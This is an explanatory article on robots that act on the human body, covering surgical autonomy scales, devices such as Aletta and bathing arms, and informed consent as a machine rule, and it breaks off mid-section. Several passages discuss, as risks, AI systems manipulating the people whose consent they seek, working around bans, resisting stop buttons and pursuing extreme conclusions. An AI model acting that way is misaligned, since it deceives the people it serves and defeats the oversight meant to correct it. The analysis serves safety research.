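# Robots that act on the human body: discretion, consent and safety

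## What robots already do to people's bodies, and what discretion and consent mean

Robots that act on the human body touch a person in order to do something to them, such as cut tissue, mill bone, draw blood, knead backs, carry food to mouths, pull sleeves onto arms or wash skin. Surgical robots have been in use the longest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, cleared its first surgical robot in 1993, and surgeons began using them widely in the early 2000s. Robots that feed, dress or wash people arrived later, and much of that work has stayed in laboratories.

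With most of these machines, a person makes the choices. When a machine makes some of its own, someone has to settle how much it may choose and what the person being touched has agreed to. *Discretion* is the range of choices a robot may make without a person approving each one. It differs from *machine autonomy*, which is how far a robot carries out a task without human control. For example, a robot can work for an hour with nobody at the controls and have no discretion, because a person fixed every movement beforehand.

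### Remote control, approved plans and machine choice

The word "robotic" covers three quite different arrangements.

A remote-controlled robot copies a person's movements. With the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console and steers the camera and instruments. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that even the newest version works this way. The robot can filter out a tremor or shrink a large hand movement into a small one, but the surgeon decides whether and where to cut.

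Other robots move by themselves but follow a plan that a person has approved in advance. TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip surgery, shapes bone to receive an implant. Its software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy, the surgeon approves it, and the robot cuts the bone while the surgeon watches. Some dental robots work similarly. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a July 2026 paper, describes machines that drill the jaw and place an implant according to a plan made before the operation, with a clinician supervising throughout.

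With machine choice, a doctor or patient approves a kind of act, and the machine rather than a person chooses the particulars. A pacemaker determines from moment to moment whether the heart needs a pulse, and a blood-drawing robot picks the vein.

The boundaries between these arrangements blur in practice. If a surgeon approves a software-generated plan after a two-second glance, the software has in practice made the choice. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review, therefore recommends against describing a medical robot with a single label. It separates what the robot can sense, plan and do; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and is responsible for the result.

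### The scale from 0 to 5

A single label is nevertheless what the field mostly uses. It comes from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, an editorial with twelve authors, one of them a science fiction writer. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, which already had official levels of automation, and offered it as "one possible framework". Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, later tightened the definitions for surgery:

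| Level | What the surgeon does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Everything | Nothing; there is no robot |
| 1, robot assistance | Controls every movement, continuously | Copies, steadies or restricts the surgeon's movements |
| 2, task autonomy | Picks a task and supplies the details | Carries out preprogrammed actions for that task |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Selects or revises a proposed plan | Proposes plans for this patient, then carries out the approved one |
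| 4, high autonomy | Approves the plan and supervises | Selects the best plan, carries it out, makes small changes on the way |
| 5, full autonomy | May step in, but need not approve anything | Plans and performs the whole procedure |

Researchers apply the autonomy scale differently. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at level 0. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot, so they put the same machines at level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still rates most commercial systems at level 0. A hospital that reads "level 1" in a brochure should ask which definition the brochure is using.

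The disagreement matters more at the top of the scale. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that highly autonomous devices are already part of ordinary medicine and that doctors accepted them without ever calling them highly autonomous. Their first example is laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Gumbs and colleagues rate this level 4, along with robotic bone milling. They say radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a preplanned dose of radiation to a target in the brain, follows the same pattern. They write that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators function at level 5 "in all but name" because these devices sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved.

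The description of the devices is sound, and it is a useful reminder that autonomous machines already operate inside the body. The autonomy levels are harder to defend. Lee and colleagues define a level 4 robot as one that selects the plan itself, so an eye laser that does what the surgeon set it to do looks more like level 2. They rate the bone-milling TSolution One at level 3 because the surgeon has the final say on the plan. Gumbs and colleagues instead judge autonomy by whether a hand or a machine alters the tissue, and they grant that the autonomy may be "programmed rather than learned".

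The pacemaker shows how machine autonomy differs from discretion. It runs without human control for years, so its machine autonomy is close to the maximum. But it has very little discretion, because it chooses among very few actions, within settings that a clinician has programmed. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a July 2026 review, states that robotic surgery has not reached the highest level of autonomy. That is compatible with what Gumbs and colleagues write, since Yang and colleagues meant level 5 for a "robotic surgeon" that performs an entire operation, which a pacemaker does not do. Someone deciding what a robot may do to a person learns little from its level alone, and should also ask for a list of the choices it can make.

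Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None reached level 4 or 5. Of the three at level 3, one milled bone, one took prostate biopsies and one harvested hair follicles. The count leaves out radiation machines because they make no incision, so it excludes one of Gumbs and colleagues' examples. The data end in 2023, but *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, from August 2026, relies on these figures, and *The robotic PIANO*, from October 2026, cites the same 2015–2023 clearances. The shares for late 2026 may well differ, and nobody seems to have published them.

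Surgical autonomy came first to bone and the cornea because a surgeon can image them, hold them still and plan the cut in advance. Soft organs are harder to operate on autonomously because they slide, stretch and bleed. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing kidney tumors, notes that most autonomy so far has gone into such structured procedures, and that autonomous surgery is still largely academic research.

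### A robot that looked autonomous

In July 2026 a team at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. Photographs show a machine with a head and two arms leaning over an operating table. Skilled surgeons controlled the robots remotely (Curl, 2026), but some news coverage overstated the machines' independence. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) described one operation as "led by a humanoid robot", although its captions described surgeons guiding the machines. The title of Curl's New York Sun article, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, went further, and the next line of the article contradicts it.

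Doctors were also present in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026). Surgeons and clinical fellows opened the animal's abdomen and placed the ports, the short tubes through which instruments pass. A senior surgeon then worked from a console with a headset showing the view from inside the animal. The robot, a Unitree G1, followed the surgeon's hands with a delay of about 156 milliseconds. No clip applier would fit the robot, so the team moved one of its arms out of the way and clipped the duct and artery by conventional keyhole surgery.

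The second robot did less than the publicity implied. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* credits one of the two operations to a "robot-robot team". According to the paper, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled back tissue in the first operation, and people gave most of the bedside help in both.

The pig operations were a real engineering result. The surgeon needed 56 minutes of active control for the first pig and 32 for the second, and neither operation had to revert to ordinary surgery. The second pig had minor bile leakage and some bleeding, which the team controlled. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot repeatedly, deploying it eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. In bench tests, the instrument tip stayed within about 1.3 millimeters of a straight line but strayed by about 10 millimeters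 on a circle, compared with roughly 1 millimeter for established surgical robots.

Throughout the operations, the robot's software converted hand movements into wrist movements, kept each instrument pivoting at its port, and smoothed out shifts caused by the animal's breathing. It did not choose what to cut, unlike the Johns Hopkins system, which worked by itself on gallbladders outside a living body. The pig operations count as level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale and level 1 on Lee and colleagues' scale. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a remote-controlled G1 held the camera while a surgeon operated on a cadaver. The paper acknowledges that the operator met the cognitive demands "for now".

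A machine's appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether the machine or a person is making the choices. The humanoid had no discretion despite its human shape, and a pacemaker acts on its own all day although nobody can see it.

### Blood, massage, food, clothes and washing

Outside surgery, the clearest case of machine choice is Aletta, a blood-drawing robot from the Dutch company Vitestro that determines where the needle goes and whether it goes in at all. In August 2026 the FDA authorized it for adults in outpatient settings, as the first standalone device that draws blood from an arm without hands-on help. The patient or a supervisor starts it by pressing a button. According to Medical Design & Development's *FDA Approves World's First Robotic Blood Draw Device*, it then uses near-infrared light and ultrasound to find a vein and tell it apart from arteries, and makes no attempt if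 it finds no suitable vein.

Aletta has better evidence behind it than many such devices. CLP Magazine reports a trial with 1,633 patients in three Dutch outpatient departments. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) reports that it performs about as well as trained staff, but the comparison covers only the attempts the robot made, and a human still handles anyone it screens out. One trained supervisor may oversee three machines at once, which raises the question of what happens when two patients need that supervisor in the same minute. 2 Minute Medicine lists oversight and escalation among the questions the authorization leaves open, along with patient acceptance and liability.

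The two-armed Aescape massage system, which reached American customers in 2024, scans the body and plans the path its arms will follow. The customer picks the routine and sets the pressure.

Feeding robots vary in how much they decide for themselves. Obi, a tabletop arm that has been on the market for years, decides almost nothing. The user uses a switch to choose a bowl and call for the spoon, which moves to a position that a caregiver has set. A research arm at the University of Washington decides more, because it works out how to pick up each piece of food.

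Dressing is harder because cloth hides the limb inside it. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a robot to pull a sleeve up volunteers' arms. They controlled it with a *learned policy*, a program trained on data to turn what a robot senses into what it does. The program chose each small movement from camera data.

In 2024, Cornell University researchers presented RABBIT, a robotic arm that bathes people in bed. It uses color and heat images to tell dry, soapy and wet skin apart, and plans its own strokes for washing, rinsing and drying.

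### Why the touch needs permission

Consent can make a touch permissible when it would otherwise be wrong. A stranger who runs a wet cloth over a woman's chest wrongs her, but a nurse who washes her at her request does not, though the nurse may touch her in exactly the same way. Benefit is no substitute for consent, so washing her after she has refused wrongs her even if she needed it and ends up cleaner and healthier.

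Permission has to come from the person whose body is involved. *Personal autonomy* is a person's authority over their own body and life, and is unrelated to machine autonomy. *Informed consent* is permission that a person gives freely, while able to decide, and with an understanding of what is proposed, its risks and the alternatives. The law also sets its own conditions for consent.

Consent is harder to give when the robot has discretion. A patient who agrees to remote-controlled surgery relies on a surgeon's judgment, as patients always have, and one who agrees to an approved plan can, at least in principle, see the plan. But a person who lets a machine choose has to consent to a whole range of actions, and nobody yet knows which of them will happen. Aletta's range is narrow and easy to describe, since it will either put a needle in a vein in your arm or not try. The range is much harder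 to describe for a robot that plans its own strokes across a naked body.

Consent also depends on *trust*, which here means relying on a robot because evidence about its behavior justifies doing so. Liking the robot is not trust in this sense, and regulatory clearance alone does not justify trust. Only 19 of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review had accompanying clinical testing data. Most of the 49 were cleared through a route in which the maker uses non-clinical testing to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A patient may feel quite sure of such a robot with little evidence about how it behaves.

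Some proposals would limit a robot's autonomy according to the kind of contact. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots in use, caps physical assistance at "supervised task autonomy" with a human supervising live. The cap is lower for clinical acts, where the robot may be at most an instrument under continuous supervision. Aletta, with one supervisor for three machines, already seems to exceed that. The scheme treats clinical acts as the most intimate contact, which doesn't match how people usually feel about their bodies. Being washed can be humiliating even though it doesn't break the skin, while a blood draw embarrasses hardly anyone. An *intimate setting* is better understood as one that involves nakedness, private body parts, bodily waste, sex or strong dependence on whoever is giving the care.

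A two-armed robot washing a person who cannot wash alone might steady a leg with one arm and move a warm cloth over the skin with the other. It could choose where to begin, how hard to press, whether to go on to the groin, and what to do when the person flinches.

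## Making informed consent the rule a robot acts by

Suppose the washing robot has finished a man's right arm and moves the cloth toward his left, which has dried soup on it. He says, "Leave that one." The robot's next action depends on which of four possible rules its designers chose.

A man with dried food on his arm refuses to let a robot wash it. A robot built to benefit him washes the arm anyway, because dried food irritates skin, and treats his refusal only as a warning that he may get upset. A robot built to do what he prefers might also wash it, if it has learned that he likes to look clean for his daughter and she is due at noon. A robot that obeys commands leaves the arm alone, but it would also obey if he forgot about the graze on his elbow and told it to scrub hard. Under a rule of informed consent, the robot washes the arm only if he wants it to and understands what washing it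 will involve.

In the preference approach, which AI researchers call *value learning*, the machine works out what people value and then tries to bring about as much of it as it can. But people make mistakes in pursuing what they want, so their behavior is an unreliable guide. A man who refuses a wash every morning may dislike washing, or he may wrongly expect cold water. *Alignment Newsletter 38*, a digest of AI safety research, notes that anyone inferring wants from behavior has to account for systematic biases, and that an impossibility result is an obstacle to doing so.

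Obedience looks like a simpler rule than informed consent, and *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* defends it as a more practical target for highly capable AI. But Raelifin, who writes about AI alignment, warns that obedient agents might subtly manipulate the people they obey. If engineers grade a washing robot on how well it carries out commands, it would score better by steering the man toward easy ones.

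### A robot that waits until its owner understands

Few people have worked on consent as a rule for machines. The *Consent* index page on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish, lists three posts. One of them, "Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?" (January 2019) by AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, sketches a robot that acts only on informed consent. Demski took the intuition from libertarian ideas and offered the approach as a very rough alternative to value learning.

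Demski starts with a golem that suffers terribly and constantly but says it wants to keep living. Someone who would kill it out of kindness cares most about pleasure and pain, while someone who would spare it probably cares about what the golem values for itself. Andrew Forrester, who discussed the case with Demski, gave a different reason for sparing it: the golem's life is nobody else's business.

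A second golem shows why that reason matters. This one hates every moment of its life and would prefer to die, but it cannot admit this to itself and believes that it loves life. Respecting its preferences seems to favor killing it, while respecting its autonomy does not. Someone could talk to the golem about what it wants, but should not try to convince it that it wants to die. A robot that is sure the man would "really" be glad of a clean arm faces a mild version of the same choice.

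Demski then imagines buying a robot that acts on this principle. It sits in the house and does nothing. Its presence does not violate the principle, because the owner put it there. Watching the owner might, but the robot has to watch to infer consent, and it assumes the owner saw the prominent warnings on the packaging. If it infers that the owner does not understand that it is watching, it may shut itself off.

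The robot remains inactive until it is confident that the owner has read the instruction booklet. The booklet recommends first giving the robot permission to discuss what commands mean. Without that permission, it cannot ask clarifying questions or warn of consequences, so it will often fail to act and not explain why. The owner can also invite it to discuss how they might work together, and it will then ask about likes, dislikes and difficulties. It will not pry, even though prying might teach it the most, because people who agree to talk about chores don't expect an interrogation and so haven't consented to one.

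Demski's working definition of informed consent is that "the human wants X and understands the consequences of the AI doing X". X is something like a probability distribution over plans rather than a single act, so it covers the things the robot might do and how likely it is to do each.

### Why the robot cannot ask about everything

Demski thinks that requiring explicit consent and letting the robot infer nothing is so impractical that it borders on meaningless, even though it would seem safer. A robot that knows its owner takes cream in coffee should add the cream without asking. If it could never rely on reasonable expectations, the owner would have to approve every motor command.

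The problem is worse with washing, because moving a cloth from wrist to elbow takes many small adjustments to angle, speed and pressure, and nobody could judge them one at a time. The man has to leave them to the robot's discretion, and each time the robot uses that discretion, it has to conclude that his permission covers the choice. *Inferred consent* is permission that a robot concludes it has from context or behavior, without an explicit statement. Any robot with discretion therefore relies on some inferred consent.

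Say the man changes his mind and tells the robot, "All right, wash my left arm." Most people would take this to cover lifting the arm by the wrist, using warm soapy water and starting at either end. It does not cover washing his chest, or holding the arm still if he pulls away. Whether it covers the armpit is unclear. The *scope of consent* is the acts, body regions, purposes and period that a permission covers. The man has stated only one act and one region, so the robot has to infer the rest or ask.

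Demski points out that a glance may be enough to show consent when two parties share a lot of context, while a clear "yes" from someone under duress should not count. Demski grants that the best argument for explicit consent is its much lower risk of misunderstanding. As a compromise, Demski suggests requiring more confidence that the person consents as the stakes rise, so that in practice the robot has to ask about anything important. Changing from long strokes to short ones would need little evidence, and moving on to the armpit would need much more. Demski notes that letting a machine measure importance creates another safety concern.

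### What the robot still has to work out

Demski concedes that a consent rule faces essentially all the conceptual difficulties of value learning, and perhaps more. The robot has to infer what the person wants, for the "consent" part, and what they believe, for the "informed" part. It can observe neither directly, and even a person who says yes may have misheard.

A commenter on the essay suggested that the robot rephrase commands. If Alice asks for coffee in bed, it could ask whether she wants it poured in bed. Rephrasing takes little effort and would catch many errors when the robot washes someone ("Your left arm up to the shoulder, but not the armpit?"), but it would not reveal whether the man remembers the graze.

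The robot also has to decide which consequences its owner needs to understand. Demski compares this with *impact measures*, which attempt to quantify how much an action changes the world so designers can penalize a machine for large side effects. A robot that walks to the store for bananas will slightly alter the weather, and eventually which hurricanes hit which cities. The owner can consent to the trip without knowing this. But if the robot chose its steps so that the hurricanes wrecked the economy, it would need separate consent for that. An impact measure has to distinguish deliberate butterfly effects from ordinary ones, which it should ignore. A measure of informed consent has to do the same, but relative to what the person expects.

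A man being washed by a robot does not need to know that washing changes which bacteria live on his skin, but he does need to know if the soap will loosen the drug patch on his upper arm. The robot can tell these effects apart only if it knows something about what matters to him, and part of the appeal of a consent rule was that the robot would not need to know this.

*Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* makes this objection. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually pointless to ask, but vital if a cat is trapped between the machine and the wall. An AI that already knows human values well can ask at the right moments and phrase its questions fairly, but an ill-intentioned one would do all it could to undermine the spirit of the requirement. On this view, asking for consent works only for an AI that already means well, and meaning well takes more knowledge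 of human values than people usually assume.

A commenter replied that a person called Alice could help Bob without knowing all his values, as long as she wanted to help him. The commenter added that she could even help an alien if she first learned how it thinks and acted very conservatively until then.

For a washing robot, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Nurses wash strangers every day using a fairly small amount of knowledge about pain, warmth, modesty and medical devices, and engineers could give a robot much of it in advance. The objection is stronger against a very powerful AI with an open-ended task, which is what *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* is mainly about.

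### Consent as insurance

If a consent rule needs so much of the same knowledge, what does it add? A commenter on Demski's essay argued that autonomy is one value among others, so a machine that had learned human values properly would respect it wherever people cared about it. The commenter saw no reason to impose autonomy on people who didn't care about it.

Demski answered that the same argument would imply that *corrigibility*, a machine's readiness to accept correction or shutdown, is unnecessary. A machine with perfect values would accept correction whenever people really wanted it to. Designers build in corrigibility anyway, because the value learning may have gone wrong. Respect for autonomy could be a similar safeguard. A machine that has to make sure people understand its plans is less likely to fulfill a request in a disastrous way that nobody foresaw. It is also less free to change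 what people want so that it can satisfy them more easily, since that usually involves fooling them.

The commenter argued that people want autonomy for its own sake, but want a corrigible machine only because it helps them get other things. The commenter then accepted a narrower form of the argument, that whatever autonomy is worth in itself, building in respect for it is useful in case value learning fails.

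According to another comment, informed consent is probably easier to learn than the whole of human values, so a machine might get it reasonably right. But it works more like a limit on the machine than a motive. A machine that partly respects informed consent has no obvious tendency to improve, whereas a partly corrigible machine would try to become more corrigible because people would prefer that.

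The insurance argument seems right for robots that touch people. A robot that mistakenly believes the man wants a wash does him no wrong if it also has to get his agreement and he says no. The protection is only partial, though, because the robot may use the same faulty model of the man to interpret his answer.

### When the robot can steer the answer

A robot that asks a person for consent may also be shaping his answer. In "Consent across power differentials" (2024), Ramana Kumar asks how to respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a great deal of control. You can manipulate any sign you use to check that you are respecting them, perhaps without meaning to. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. By choosing the setting, the babysitter largely chooses what the child will ask for.

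Kumar deliberately sets malice aside. The problem remains even when the more powerful party sincerely wants to respect the weaker one, and it can come from greater strength, speed, knowledge or skill at prediction. A washing robot chooses when to ask, how to word the question, and how the man is lying when he hears it. If its engineers count each "yes" as a success, it could learn to ask when he is drowsy, or when he is already wet and a refusal would leave him cold, and it would still log consent every time. Requiring the robot to persuade and never manipulate would not help much. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, finds it hard to draw a principled line between manipulation and rational persuasion by someone with great rhetorical skill and insight into the listener.

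Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. Informing people and getting their agreement once is not enough, because they need room to change their minds and to notice things they had not anticipated. The rule therefore includes *withdrawal*, taking back consent after giving it, from the start.

Several people replied to Kumar:

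- One recommended that the stronger party avoid learning things it could use to meddle, much as parents should leave children some privacy. A robot could follow this by keeping no record of when the man is most compliant, although it does need to know how he reacts to pain.
- Others doubted that anyone could or should remove the power difference between, say, an adult and a small child, because doing so would mean abandoning the duty of care. One of them proposed that the stronger party build the best model it can of the weaker one, correct it after every surprise, and negotiate with the model as an equal. This has an obvious weakness, in that the robot would be supplying both sides of the negotiation.
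- Another argued that consent presupposes that each person is the best available judge of their own well-being. A far more intelligent and benevolent machine should then sometimes act without consent, just as a babysitter distracts a baby from danger.

Another reply cited Richard Ngo's suggestion that caring about someone's welfare, as you define it, is mainly appropriate for those much less capable than you. Kumar was wary of this because it invites paternalism, and that wariness is justified here. The man needs help because he can't move well enough to wash, which has no bearing on whether he can decide who touches his arm.

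Dependent people can sometimes consent. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa hold that predatory relationships with large power imbalances, such as those between professors and students, are wrong but not always nonconsensual. By the same reasoning, the man's consent to the robot can be real even if the arrangement is unfair, for instance because his care home offers no other way to get clean.

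### Nine conditions for valid consent

Demski's definition has two conditions, wanting and understanding, while Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, gives nine. Singh writes about software agents that act for people, such as an app that shares a photograph of its user with friends, and argues that ideally everyone whom an action might harm should consent to it. Singh focuses on how an agent behaves once it is running and its decisions affect people, whereas most work on responsible AI concerns how developers design a system.

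Singh's conditions fall into three groups. Visibility and free will concern consent as a public act. Truth, capacity, cognition and attention concern the person's state of mind. Statutes, power and honesty concern the social setting.

| Singh's condition | What it requires | For the man's arm |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The person communicates consent | He says yes or holds out the arm |
| Free will | Nobody coerces the person | Nobody has threatened to delay his lunch |
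| Truth | The person's beliefs are true and complete | He knows the soap will sting the graze |
| Capacity | The person is mentally fit | He is not delirious with fever |
| Cognition | The person believes and intends it | He meant the nod as a yes |
| Attention | The person is using their mental faculties | He was not half asleep |
| Statutes | The person meets legal criteria, such as age | He is an adult |
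| Power | The party receiving consent does not subjugate the person | He can refuse without losing his care |
| Honesty | The party receiving consent does not mislead the person | The robot did not call a full wash "a quick wipe" |

A camera and a microphone can establish visibility and give some evidence of attention. They reveal little about coercion and nothing about whether the care home punishes refusals. Someone other than the robot has to make sure most of these conditions are met before it starts, and keep checking them.

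The list also exposes a weakness in Demski's booklet. Singh criticizes "notice and choice", the practice of disclosing what a company will do with people's data and asking them to agree, because people accept complicated terms that they can't negotiate. A commenter made the same complaint to Demski, using cookie notices as the example. Unlike a cookie notice, though, Demski's robot waits for evidence that its owner has understood the booklet. Singh wants consent that is explicit without being tedious, but presents this as an open research problem.

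Singh also borrows a distinction between wrongdoing and culpability from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. Someone who acts without another person's real consent does wrong, whatever they believed, and is culpable if they did not believe they had consent. If the robot mistakes a tremor for a nod and washes the man's arm, it has touched him without his consent, however good its evidence was, though high confidence may reduce the blame on its makers.

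### Should some acts be forbidden outright?

A designer who distrusts all this inference might add absolute prohibitions, such as never holding a person down to wash them. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for constraints of this kind, which no amount of benefit can override. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, it has far more likely gone wrong than found something we would want it to do. Similarly, if the washing robot calculates that pinning down a screaming man is the best plan, the robot is more likely to be faulty than correct.

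Barrington proposes two ways to train such a system. The first is to penalize unacceptable risks even when they turn out well. A system that prescribes a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient is penalized even if the patient recovers. By analogy, engineers would penalize the robot for washing the man against his will even if he later said he was glad. The second is to train one module to propose whatever scores best and another to veto anything too risky before the system acts on it.

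Prohibitions could also help with corrigibility. Designers have struggled to make a machine exactly indifferent to whether someone presses its stop button. Under Barrington's scheme, a machine can prefer to keep going, as long as it has absolute duties not to interfere with the button and to comply when someone presses it.

Machines may still look for ways around a ban. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* predicts that much of AI safety will rest on something like "virtuous" or "deontological" motives, which make a machine rule out certain conduct rather than share all our long-term goals. But it notes that a machine may turn to the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest thing to the forbidden act that the ban does not cover. For example, a robot forbidden to grip a man's arm might position its second arm so that he can't pull away.

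Risk is the harder problem. D'Alessandro points out that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a machine forbidden to take that chance could almost never act. Allowing risks below a threshold lets it act, but any threshold is arbitrary. A threshold alone also gives the machine no reason to pick the less harmful of two forbidden acts when it has no other option.

Barrington solves this by multiplying the seriousness of each violation by its probability, then rounding. Suppose tearing the man's skin counts as −100 and the robot rounds to the nearest whole number. A stroke with a 0.4% chance of tearing it scores −0.4, which rounds to zero, so the robot may go ahead if the benefit is worth the risk. At 0.6% the score is −0.6, which rounds to −1, and the robot must choose a gentler stroke if it has one, however dirty the arm is. If every option is forbidden, the robot can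 still tell that an option scored −1 is better than one scored −50.

Small risks add up, however, even when each stroke is permissible on its own. If the risks are independent, a hundred strokes at 0.4% each carry about a 33% chance of at least one tear. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as a machine uses up its allowance of risk. D'Alessandro concludes that no theory of this kind has yet won wide acceptance or avoided all the problem cases. Someone also still has to choose the value of −100.

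D'Alessandro also warns about moral theories that forbid imposing serious harm on anyone without their consent. Nobody can consent to being born, and every life includes some serious harm, so a powerful AI that applied such a theory strictly might conclude that people should stop having children and work toward that end. A washing robot doesn't pose that risk, but an absolute consent rule would make it leave an unconscious man lying in his own waste because he cannot agree to be washed. Demski noticed much the same problem with changing a baby's diaper.

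Absolute limits suit things the robot can measure, such as how hard it presses or whether it has moved after hearing the word "stop". No sensor measures consent, so a ban on touching people without their consent can only be as reliable as the robot's guess about what the person wants and understands.

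## Choosing which decisions to give the robot, and its physical limits

Washing someone involves at least six decisions: whether to begin, where to touch, in what order, how hard to press, when to pause and when to end. These decisions can be split between different parties. For example, the man might choose which parts of his body the robot washes and let the robot decide how hard to press, while a caregiver decides whether his skin is fit for washing that day.

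Designers can divide each decision further. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, did this for medical machines in a 2017 technical report, IEC TR 60601-4-1. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) lists the report's four functions: *generating* options for what the robot could do, *selecting* one, *executing* it, and *monitoring* how it goes. In deciding how hard to scrub the man's forearm, the robot might suggest a light stroke or a firm one, and the man might pick the light one. The robot would then make the stroke, and both would monitor whether it hurt.

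The scale from 0 to 5 combines these four functions into one number, so a robot's level shows little about who makes which decisions. Most of a robot's discretion lies in selecting, but generating options also gives it some influence because it can leave things out. If the robot asks "Arm first or leg first?", the man may not realize that he could answer "neither." He must be able to refuse whether or not the robot offers that option.

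Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, use the four functions to divide work between a surgeon and a proposed AI assistant. The assistant would generate small movement goals, monitor the tissue and instruments, and execute movements within fixed limits, and the surgeon could override it at any moment. For selection, the surgeon picks the task, such as holding back a flap of tissue, and the assistant picks only among small movements inside limits that people approved beforehand. The same split suits washing, where the man can choose "left arm" and the robot can choose the strokes.

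### Who should make each decision

Whether the robot should make a decision depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake, how sensitive the body region is, how well the robot can sense the relevant fact, and whether a person has time to step in.

The harder a mistake is to undo, the stronger the case for having a person approve the choice first. The robot can choose which arm to start with, because starting on the wrong one wastes only a minute. The case for approval is stronger when a choice could tear skin, which can take weeks to heal, or lead to an unwanted touch to the groin, which can't be undone.

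The physically sensitive parts of the body are often not the socially sensitive ones. The skin on an old man's shin may tear easily, but he probably doesn't mind who sees it. His buttocks are better padded, but he may not want anyone to touch them. The robot should therefore limit its force on the shin and ask before touching the buttocks.

The robot senses some things better than a person does. A force sensor can measure pressure many times a second, even where the man being bathed has lost feeling. RABBIT, the bathing arm from Cornell, can tell soapy skin from wet skin. But no sensor can detect that he would rather not be bathed until his daughter has left.

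Whether the robot or the person should make a decision depends partly on how quickly it must be made. A person may need a second or more to notice that something is wrong and say so. An arm that presses too hard may have done harm by then, so the robot has to limit the force itself. When moving from the belly to the groin, the robot can take as long as its designers like, so it can wait for the person's answer on the way.

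These considerations conflict when the robot presses on fragile skin. A tear is hard to undo, which is a reason to ask a person, but nobody can approve every change of pressure in time. The solution is to split the decision, as Wang and colleagues do. A caregiver who has looked at the skin sets a maximum pressure before the wash, the man says what pressure feels right, and the robot makes adjustments that stay below both levels.

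The table below works through the whole wash for a man who can speak and can decide for himself.

| Decision | Who generates options | Who selects | Who executes | Who monitors | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to begin | Robot or caregiver suggests a time | The man | Robot, once he agrees | Caregiver checks his skin and alertness first | No sensor can establish that he wants a wash |
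| Where: arms, lower legs, back | Robot lists the regions | The man, before the wash | Robot | Robot and the man | He can easily name these regions in advance |
| Where: chest, groin, buttocks | The man or caregiver | The man, separately for each region | Robot if he chooses it, otherwise caregiver | The man, with a caregiver close by | Nobody can undo an unwanted touch |
| In what order | Robot | Robot, unless the man has a preference | Robot | The man | A poor choice costs little |
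| How hard | Robot | Robot, below the caregiver's ceiling and the man's own limit | Robot | Force sensors, the man, and a caregiver who inspects the skin afterward | Pressure changes too fast for a person to approve |
| When to pause | Anyone | The man, caregiver or robot, each acting alone | Robot | All three | A needless pause does little harm |
| When to end | Robot reports which areas are clean | The man; caregiver or robot may end early | Robot moves both arms clear | Caregiver | The robot can sense soap, but not whether he has had enough |

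Any of the three can pause the wash, but only the man can restart it, since he may have a reason for waiting that nobody else can see. The robot has the most freedom in choosing the order in which it washes the body, though a caregiver would still set one rule in advance: a cloth used on the groin never goes back to the face.

The decisions could reasonably be assigned in other ways. A man who has used the robot for a year might let it begin at eight every morning unless he objects, and a man who hates surprises might want to set the order himself.

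### How much choice people want a robot to have

Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026), in *SRL Proxemics*, fitted 18 volunteers with a backpack carrying two robotic arms. A hidden operator steered the arms with a rod, which let the researchers try out rules without first building a robot that could follow them. The volunteers passed cups to and from the arms and sorted snack packets with them. In one condition, the operator simulated a highly autonomous robot by following the same fixed script for every volunteer. In the other, the operator followed rules that each volunteer had written about where and how the arms could move.

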